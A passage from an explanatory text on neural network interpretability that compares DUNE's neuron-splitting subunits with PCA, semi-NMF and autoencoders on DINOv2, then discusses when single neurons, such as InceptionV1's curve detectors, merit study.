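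In the example with separate inputs for A and B, one subunit computes 2A and the other computes B. This split is perfect because each neuron below responds to only one concept. Suppose instead that a later neuron adds up the two toy neurons, giving 3A + 3B. Inputs with only A produce contributions of 2 from neuron 1 and 1 from neuron 2, and inputs with only B produce 1 and 2. DUNE can find both groups of inputs, but at best it gives neuron 1 to one subunit and neuron 2 to the other, so both subunits still respond to A and B. Isolating A would require subtracting neuron 2, and DUNE never reverses the sign of a weight.

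Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with other methods on DINOv2, a vision transformer. *Coherence* measures how similar a unit's strongest examples are to each other in DINOv2's representation, and *concept match* measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation across the whole dataset. They also used three models that process images and text to rate how coherent the examples were, then ranked all 12 methods. The last two columns show the accuracy of a classifier that uses the reconstructed activations, and the share of variance preserved.

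| Units | Coherence | Concept match | Judges' rank | Accuracy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 9 | 84.3% | 100% |
| PCA | 33.0 | 14.5 | 5 | 81.8% | 84% |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 1 | 78.3% | 57% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 3 | 82.9% | 90% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 2 | 84.3% | 100% |

DUNE's subunits are much easier to interpret than the original neurons on all three measures. But its perfect scores for accuracy and variance follow from the way it divides the weights, so they are not evidence that it divided them correctly. Cutting every neuron into two identical halves would also preserve 100 per cent of the variance. The judges preferred semi-NMF, which lost more information than any other method in the table. They also ranked PCA above the original neurons, although PCA scored lower on coherence, so no single measure is enough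 to compare the methods.

Changing the subunits is a better test. The researchers built DUNE into an image-captioning model and suppressed the subunits most responsible for a particular object, such as a cake. At several levels of removal, the captions kept more of the other objects than when they suppressed original neurons or autoencoder features. This suggests that the subunits separate the object from other things at least well enough for this purpose.

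DUNE works on linear layers and 1 × 1 convolutions but not yet on attention heads. Because it splits each neuron independently, it may create many copies of the same feature. If ten neurons respond partly to cars, it could produce ten separate car subunits. A factoring method can represent cars with a single direction, though this usually introduces some reconstruction error.

### When to study a single neuron

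Some neurons are still sensible units of analysis. The strongest examples are the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which respond to curves at particular angles. Olah and colleagues checked them in seven ways. They looked at images that strongly activated the neurons, images generated to activate them, and artificial curves. When they rotated real curves, one neuron's response faded as the next one's grew. They also examined the weights that build the detectors and the later neurons that use them, and wrote a set of weights by hand that behaved much like the originals. But they don't rule out that the neurons also respond to a second kind of input that is rare or activates them only weakly.

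Few neurons are worth that much work. A neuron is a good candidate if one concept or a short formula predicts its activation over the whole range, and if changing the neuron affects the output in the way the concept implies. Neurons that follow a ReLU or another nonlinearity are more likely to align with features than coordinates of a residual stream are. A neuron can also be worth studying for its effects, for example if removing it changes an important output. If it turns out to be polysemantic, the researcher can describe its separate responses or look for the direction that isolates the one that matters.
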